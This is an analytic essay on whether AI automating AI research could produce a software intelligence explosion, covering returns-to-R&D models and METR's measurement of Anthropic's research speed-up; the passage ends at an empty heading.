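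The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose a company has put 1,000 researcher-years into its software, and the next 1,000 make it four times as efficient. Efficiency has then doubled twice, so r is 2.

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

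A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. As before, λ sets how much speed extra workers add. It is easiest to begin with λ = 1, so that twice the labour gives twice the speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate at which software improves:

g = E / A^β

When A^β doubles, the same percentage gain takes twice as much labour. The equation also implies that A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research effort, so r = 1/β.

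As long as people do the research, a company has to keep hiring just to maintain its pace. After full automation, the software itself supplies the labour. If it becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A:

g = constant × A^(1 − 1/r)

Suppose software efficiency doubles and the AI workforce doubles with it. At r = 2, the next doubling in efficiency takes 1.41 times as much labour as the last, so the pace rises by 41%. At r = 1, it takes twice as much labour and the pace stays the same. At r = 0.5, it takes four times as much and the pace halves. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the same two paths, rapid and potentially hyperbolic growth or gradual slowing.

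Chan and colleagues estimate that even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply a fully automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### How much better the software would have to become

For the pace to rise tenfold, A^(1 − 1/r) has to reach 10. Solving for A gives:

required improvement in software = 10^(r/(r−1))

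The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the recent rate that Chan and colleagues use.

| r | Change in pace each time software doubles | Improvement needed for a tenfold pace | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +41% | 100 times | 14 months |
| 1.5 | +26% | 1,000 times | 20 months |
| 1.2 | +12% | 1 million times | 3 years |
| 1.1 | +7% | 100 billion times | 5.5 years |
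| 1 | None | Impossible | Never |
| 0.8 | −16% | Impossible | Never |

An r slightly above 1 is therefore enough for progress to accelerate, but may not be enough for it to reach a tenfold pace. For comparison, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold in seven years.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden guess that once AI can fully automate AI research, training could still become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching physical limits. The first of the estimate's two parts compares AI with people. By a rough estimate, the brain does 10^24 calculations while a person grows up and learns. If the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 calculations to train and is about as good as a human expert, AI learns 10,000 times less efficiently than people do. Davidson and Houlden widen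 this to between 100 and a million times.

The second part is how much better than people machines could learn. People see little data for the size of their brains because their lives are short, and they spend little of their time studying any one subject. A machine could also learn from better material and share its knowledge without putting it into words. Multiplying guesses for these and other factors gives a range of 10^4 to 10^14. Davidson and Houlden find the upper figure extremely high and suspect some double counting, so they reduce it to 10^10.

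If their range is right, there is easily enough room for a 1,000-fold improvement, so an r of 1.5 would be high enough. An r of 1.2 would require a million-fold improvement, which is all the room available at the low end of the range. An r of 1.1 would require a 10^11-fold improvement, which is the middle of the range. Even these figures are too optimistic, because the formula holds r constant, but r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

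### Estimates of r

Tadepalli compares published estimates, most of which have central values a little above 1:

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
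| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Ho and Whitfill also studied reinforcement learning, where their 90% credible interval is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. Their central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only the interval for language models excludes 1.

To estimate r, Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of software efficiency in each field with the growth of published research, which they used as a proxy for effort. But research in one field can help another. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work on computer vision. A count of language papers misses that work, but adding every vision paper would include much unrelated work. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that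 the rate was constant.

They also estimated r from OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and training efficiency by about 1.1. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, total input grew by about 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1 / 1.15, or just under 1.

All of these figures come from years when experiment compute grew rapidly, but in a software-driven explosion only labour grows. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under the Cobb-Douglas function, fixed compute cuts r to a third, which puts all their estimates below 1. If compute had less weight, r would fall less. The language estimate of 1.89 stays above 1 if compute's weight is below about 47%, so the equal weights that Cotra assumes would put it just below 1. The two conflicting estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* therefore affect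 whether the speed-up grows or fades, as well as how large it can get.

### Tenfold within a year and a half?

Chan and colleagues assume that AI has fully automated AI research and that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to software quality. They leave out limits on compute and data, and average Ho and Whitfill's results across the three fields. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

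The pace then rises with A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of software makes the pace 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. After about 8.5 doublings, a 370-fold improvement, the pace is ten times as fast. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. Adding up the first nine gives:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The calculation starts from today's pace of progress and leaves out any sudden jump when AI takes over the work, so in that respect it may underestimate the speed-up.

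The tenfold figure refers to software progress. By the earlier calculation, tenfold overall progress requires software progress to be about 19 times as fast, which happens only about a month later in this model. If the doublings kept shortening in the same way, software would become infinitely good after about 19 months in total, and the arithmetic would break down. Software progress would exceed tenfold speed for only about two months before then, so the model cannot show whether a company could sustain that speed for six months.

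The result depends heavily on λ as well as on r. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This conflicts with the evidence that larger teams duplicate work and lose time coordinating, and both Tadepalli and Ord restrict λ to 1 or less. When λ is not 1, the improvement needed for a tenfold pace becomes 10^(1/(λ−β)). Keeping r at 1.39 gives:

| λ | Improvement needed for a tenfold pace | Time to a tenfold pace |
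|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 370 times | 17 months |
| 1 | 3,900 times | 23 months |
| 0.6 | About 1 million times | 3 years |

Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6 before allowing for compute. That value lengthens the year and a half to three years, even though r is unchanged.

Chan and colleagues discuss other reasons r could differ from the estimates. Some past gains may depend on growing compute, so r would be lower if compute stopped growing. But most estimates leave out post-training and better tools, and including them could raise r. Improving the AI could also add more to research than running extra copies, because one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. The usual estimates measure training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running a model, and nobody knows whether r is similar for both. Economists have also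 tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

The 17 months begin only at full automation. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden add an initial jump in speed and limits on compute and on how good software can become. They simulate the company that Forethought described to the five AI researchers, with 30 fast AI copies in place of each employee. Its compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the research for safety or legal checks. The simulation calculates how long each successive doubling of the software takes.

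Four numbers determine the result:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of AI progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Surveys of AI researchers implied an initial speed-up of 10, 21 or 28 times, depending on the question. A simple calculation gave 15 times, from multiplying a factor of 5.5 for faster thinking by 2.8 for extra copies. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI will probably have already found many of the easy improvements.

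They built their estimate of r in steps, starting from data on computer vision:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI workers more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Post-training and better tools also help | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
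| Returns worsen before full automation, assumed around 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments to r are much larger than the gap between its final value and 1, so a different judgement at any step could turn acceleration into slowing. For example, Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to account for fixed compute. If they used Ho and Whitfill's factor of three, r would be about 0.75 after the hardware adjustment, even before the last reduction.

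Next, the simulation draws random values for the four parameters many times and counts the outcomes. It also lowers r steadily as the software improves, until r reaches zero at the limit.

| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into a year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| More than 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the figures for a year to 60% and 20%, and put little faith in the exact numbers. Three years of progress is roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, or from GPT-3.5 to o3. The 20% refers to an average tenfold speed-up of overall AI progress for a full year, which is harder than reaching that speed briefly. With fixed compute, this requires twenty years' worth of software progress. Growing compute would add some progress.

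At the median settings, the initial jump matters more than the feedback loop. With r at 1.2 and an exponent of 0.3, each doubling of software raises the pace by only about 3.5%, and r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. A year of tenfold speed-up therefore usually requires both an initial jump of more than eightfold and a higher r.

Davidson and Houlden also tested two variations. Making the company retrain its models from scratch hardly changed the results. When AI took over gradually, the chance of more than ten years of progress in a single year rose to 32%. They think this is because that version starts with a higher r and with software further from its limits.

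A speed-up that fades can still last long enough to count as an explosion. Suppose automation immediately makes software progress 20 times as fast, with an exponent of 0.3 and a normal doubling time of three months, as in their model. If r stays at 0.9, the pace takes about six and a half months to fall to ten times normal. If r stays at 0.6, it takes about one month. So software progress can stay at least ten times as fast as normal for six months even with r below 1, but only if the initial jump is very large.

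### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the models so far, twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, whatever their abilities. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

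An explosion requires AI to get cheaper to run and to take on new tasks, both fast enough. If AI gets cheaper but can't take on new tasks, people become the bottleneck. If it takes on new tasks without getting cheaper, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more work. Fast progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other indefinitely.

Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each. For efficiency, he mainly uses the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, combined with three estimates based on training. Together these imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.07.

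Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Based on how working time is split between short and long tasks in METR's collection, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of time horizon growth that he attributes to software, because an explosion without extra chips cannot use the rest. This gives an r of 3.45 for capability.

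Both values exceed 1, but both are uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both improve fast enough, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which was true in 80% of the simulations. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of how quickly the cost of running AI falls would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than any other data.

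Tadepalli's definition of an explosion sets no minimum speed. If r is 1.07, then by the earlier formula software would have to become about 10^15 times as efficient before the pace rose tenfold. Many of the simulated explosions might therefore reach physical limits before they produced a tenfold speed-up. The model also covers only the compute that runs AI workers, so a shortage of compute for experiments could stop an explosion even when both conditions hold.

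The assumption about time horizons is also weak. Some short tasks, such as judging which of two research directions is more promising, may stay hard for AI even after it can do much longer tasks with clear goals.

### When the slow share of the work shrinks

Tadepalli's model connects r with Amdahl's law. If AI could do its own share of the work instantly, the most research that a company could do, compared with people alone, would be:

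highest research output = (share of work left to people)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0, where tasks cannot make up for each other, the maximum speed-up is 1 divided by the slow share, as in Amdahl's law. Unlike Amdahl's fixed share, the slow share shrinks as AI learns new tasks. But ideas also get harder to find, and with λ = 1, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the labour needed for the next percentage gain. The slow share therefore has to at least halve with each doubling to keep the highest possible pace from dropping.

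At two hypothetical companies, people still have to do 40% of the work at first. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human share by three fifths at the first company, which is close to Tadepalli's central estimate, and by only a third at the second. Both companies have σ = 0, and each one's pace is measured relative to the pace of people working alone at the start.

| Doublings of cumulative research | Human share, first company | Highest pace, first company | Human share, second company | Highest pace, second company |
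|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.5 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 16% | 3.1 | 27% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.9 | 12% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 7.6 | 5% | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.07% | 11.9 | 2.3% | 0.3 |

The first company can exceed a tenfold speed-up after its cumulative research doubles seven times, if its AI is also cheap enough to do nearly all the work almost instantly. Those doublings would take more than five years if cumulative research grew only as fast as staff numbers have recently, though AI labour could shorten this.

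The second company never reaches a tenfold speed-up. After seven doublings, only 2.3% of the original work still needs people, so Amdahl's law alone would allow a 43-fold speed-up. But each gain now takes 128 times as much labour as at the start, so the company progresses at a third of its original pace. Even extensive automation is therefore not enough if it arrives too slowly.

Flexibility between tasks changes the outcome. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the second company's ceiling starts at about 10 and rises by 41% with every doubling. If some of the slow work, such as waiting for experiments that have to happen in order, never shrinks, even the first company's acceleration eventually ends.

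### Where the acceleration levels off

Ord expects the generation time, the time from one AI system to the better one it helps build, to stop falling eventually. A company can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but pre-training takes months and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Repeatedly redesigning only the tools would soon exhaust the gains from doing so, because the underlying model would stay the same.

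Ord therefore describes an explosion in phases. At first, progress is exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, if each generation still improves AI by the same percentage. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some limit.

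The pace could rise tenfold in this account without growth heading for infinity. If each generation brings the same percentage gain, the generation time has to fall to a tenth of its length, for example from three months to nine days. If a generation cannot take less than a month, each one would have to bring more than three times as many doublings as before. Trammell's limit on how many workers can usefully share a piece of research could also keep the faster exponential growth below a tenfold pace.

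For this reason, Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Rising growth rates alone do not show that progress is heading for a singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity in a finite time.

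AI can also speed up research outside software. Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors in which a discovery in one, such as software, makes research in others, such as chip design, more productive. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for further research. Cunningham and colleagues note that this extra money could relieve shortages of compute and data.

Growth in the network becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. So even if software research has an r below 1 and its speed-up would fade on its own, help from other sectors could keep it accelerating. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to trends in AI progress, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of research elsewhere, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. However, the loops through hardware and investment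 are slower than the software loop.

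## Measuring the speed-up inside AI companies

Forecasts of an acceleration start from how much AI speeds up research today. Staff surveys are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to misread. Counts of code and automated work are more reliable, but they measure activity rather than results. Controlled trials measure results, though only on single tasks. Trends in the capabilities of a company's models come closest to measuring overall AI progress, but they don't show what caused it.

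### What staff report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful a person's work has become).

The median answer was 3 times for speed. For value, it ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across METR's three questions. Value is the better guide to labour uplift, since speed also counts extras like the 40 charts described earlier. On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

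METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents reported a value gain of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about its earlier research on how people misjudge their speed. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the staff who do the work.

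Companies' own surveys have been cruder. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for the system cards of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and its fourfold figure for Mythos Preview came from a Slack poll of 130 people. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

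In October 2026, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average answer was about 12 times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### Eight times as much code

Merged code is easier to count, but Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity and not quality. The baseline is also slightly unclear, since Thomas Kwa gives it as 2021 to 2024, while Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying 2021 to 2025. If the baseline includes 2025, when agents were already writing code, the rise from when people wrote nearly all the code is somewhat more than eightfold.

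Kwa works out what labour uplift the eightfold rise implies. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

In this version, researchers keep splitting their time equally, so the amount of other work stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

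The more general version allows any elasticity of substitution, σ, between coding and other work. Researchers now change how they divide their time, and the three quantities are linked by:

increase in code = (coding speed-up)^σ / (labour uplift)^(σ−1)

| σ | Coding speed-up that gives eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
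| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

The last column hardly changes because two effects almost cancel. If extra code can't make up for a shortage of other work, researchers would write eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If extra code can make up for the shortage, researchers move most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. The cancellation is a coincidence, and it is closest when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

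Kwa then considers why the uplift could be smaller. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which is the middle of METR's wide range, the real increase in code is only 4.4-fold and the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start and he thinks the newer models are not much wordier.

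A harder problem is the assumption that researchers divide their time to make the most progress. Some may instead write more code because agents have made it fun. But AI also helps with work besides coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. By Greenblatt's formula, this makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress is then about 1.3 times as fast if software supplied half of past progress, or 1.4 times if it supplied two thirds. In April 2026, Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short of" a doubling of overall progress, which is consistent with Kwa's figure.

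### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did 26% of the original work instantly and didn't help with the rest, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The actual speed-up could be higher because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely, or lower if the 26% includes many tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

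The trend in automation may be more informative than its current level. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

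OpenAI's September 2026 report on research acceleration measures use even more directly, showing what researchers spend on AI as well as the agent running times and experiment counts described earlier. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads from OpenAI's graph that spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day. The true cost to OpenAI may be much lower, but dprkay still expects room for only a few more doublings. These figures show that researchers rely on agents heavily enough to use a great deal of compute, but they don't measure how much sooner OpenAI's next model will arrive.

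### What controlled trials found

A controlled trial can test whether people who feel faster with AI are actually faster. In early 2025, METR randomly decided whether 16 open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of the gap to the developers' inexperience with AI tools.

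The slowdown found in the trial is out of date because the models used were much weaker than today's. The gap between perceived and actual speed still matters because it shows that competent professionals can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). They may be the people AI helps most, so leaving them out probably makes the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, so METR could not reliably tell how long each task took.

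Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. METR also says such trials become more expensive over time because of the extra effort needed to complete tasks without AI.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how quickly people finish separate tasks, not whether finishing them sooner produces a better model sooner. A company could test that by stopping half of its researchers from using AI for a year, but no company is likely to do so.

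### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR avoided this problem by looking at the models that Anthropic's research produced. Its assessment appeared on 5 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees was at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to try them.

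METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free AI use. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access.

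In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to dprkay, the newer trend is about 29 points a year, which implies the earlier one was about 15.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that uncertainty is considerable. Epoch AI's public index gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134, with a range from 130 to 139. The method adds further uncertainty. METR's estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

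When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 would understate Anthropic's progress.

Benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers. In another study, listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a well-known coding benchmark. A gap between scores and usefulness would not affect the measured speed-up if it stayed constant, because it would be present in both periods, but a widening gap would exaggerate the speed-up. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the maximum.

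METR therefore did not rely on AECI alone. Most of the team concluded from all the evidence they saw that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the baseline period, though they would not have been surprised by a speed-up nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This was higher than many people who follow the subject had expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

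### AI's share, and what Anthropic redacted

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. METR thinks other factors probably had a large influence when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that does not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

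Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

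METR could still state its overall conclusions and mark where a redaction mattered. Readers can therefore partly check the AECI trend, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Even if METR is right, the finding would be little evidence about whether a tenfold speed-up is possible. As calculated earlier, making half of the work ten times faster makes the whole 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast, whether or not the other half is a severe bottleneck. A company whose progress is only twice as fast might therefore barely notice a bottleneck that would limit the speed-up to four- or fivefold.

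METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Anthropic's statement in August

Three months earlier, Anthropic had given a lower figure. In its August risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

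The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

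The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

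Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. That week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Before METR's assessment, much of the evidence for an acceleration came from one model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's jump in capability, gives two reasons for caution. First, Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus, so Anthropic may have used more compute than its earlier trend suggested, and later models could return to a slower pace. Second, Anthropic might optimise its models for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own scores higher than those Epoch AI measures independently. The technology writer Ramez Naam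 tried to correct for this by rescaling the model's score to match public ones.

METR's later data are strong evidence against a temporary jump. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could still fit a single step at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but the unreleased models continue along the faster trend. METR is also confident that training compute was not responsible, which further weakens the case for a temporary jump. The speed-up may still be smaller, however. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change in the trend afterwards, the new trend was 1.63 times as steep as the old one. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the new model raised this to 1.69.

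The worry about internal benchmarks is harder to dismiss. The figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, as one would expect if Anthropic's scores were too favourable to its recent models. But METR gives other explanations for the fall, and outsiders can't choose between them without the redacted evidence.

Another possibility is that Anthropic adopted a new training method later than OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's trend did not steepen until late 2025, when it changed by a similar amount and with a similar shape. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both accelerations.

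This also affects the choice of baseline. If Anthropic's models did not accelerate in 2024, the company is now moving about twice as fast as its earlier rate. If we assumed instead that it had followed the path of the leading models, the figure would be four times.

METR and nostalgebraist agree that factors other than AI contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025, but they disagree about what sustains it a year later. A new training method could produce a steeper trend for a while without any help from AI, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration are redacted.

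In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts the acceleration but disputes how much of it AI caused. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, because they can't use their extra ideas without testing them. Greenblatt's formula multiplies labour uplift to the power 0.55 by the increase in R&D compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, doubling the pace of software progress takes a labour uplift of about 3.5 if R&D compute stays on trend, but only 2 if the company has twice as much R&D compute as on its old trend. After allowing for extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to less than 1.5 times the old trend.

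METR's confident statement about training compute does not rule this out, because experiments use a separate part of the company's chips. However, Tadepalli's argument depends on how much R&D compute Anthropic added, which he infers from the company's incentives. If he is right, a tenfold speed-up looks harder to reach, since AI labour can grow much faster than the supply of chips.

### Judging a claimed speed-up

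These sources suggest a procedure for checking a company's claim. The 12-fold figure from Anthropic's polls serves as an example.

1. Find out what has become faster, and compared with what. The polls asked staff about their own work with the best internal model.
2. If the figure describes speed, convert it to value. In METR's survey, a median speed gain of 3 went with a median value gain of 1.4 to 2. The same ratio turns 12 into a labour uplift of 5.6 to 8.
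3. Convert labour uplift into overall progress. By the square-root rule, software progress is 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast. If software supplied half of past progress and compute stays on trend, overall progress is 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast.
4. Compare the answer with the models' capabilities, using several statistical methods. Epoch AI, for example, fitted seven kinds of trend to test for acceleration, from a straight line to an exponential. For Anthropic, METR's main estimate of 1.9 agrees with the converted poll, but its estimate of 1.4 does not.
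5. Subtract what other causes contributed, including hiring, new training methods and extra compute for experiments.
6. Check that the speed-up has lasted for at least six months and that newer models confirm it.

The agreement in the fourth step is encouraging but weak evidence. The survey covered mostly people outside AI companies, and their ratio of speed to value may not apply to Anthropic's researchers. The conversion also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Because of that difficulty, Cotra thinks doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 10.

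### From twofold to tenfold

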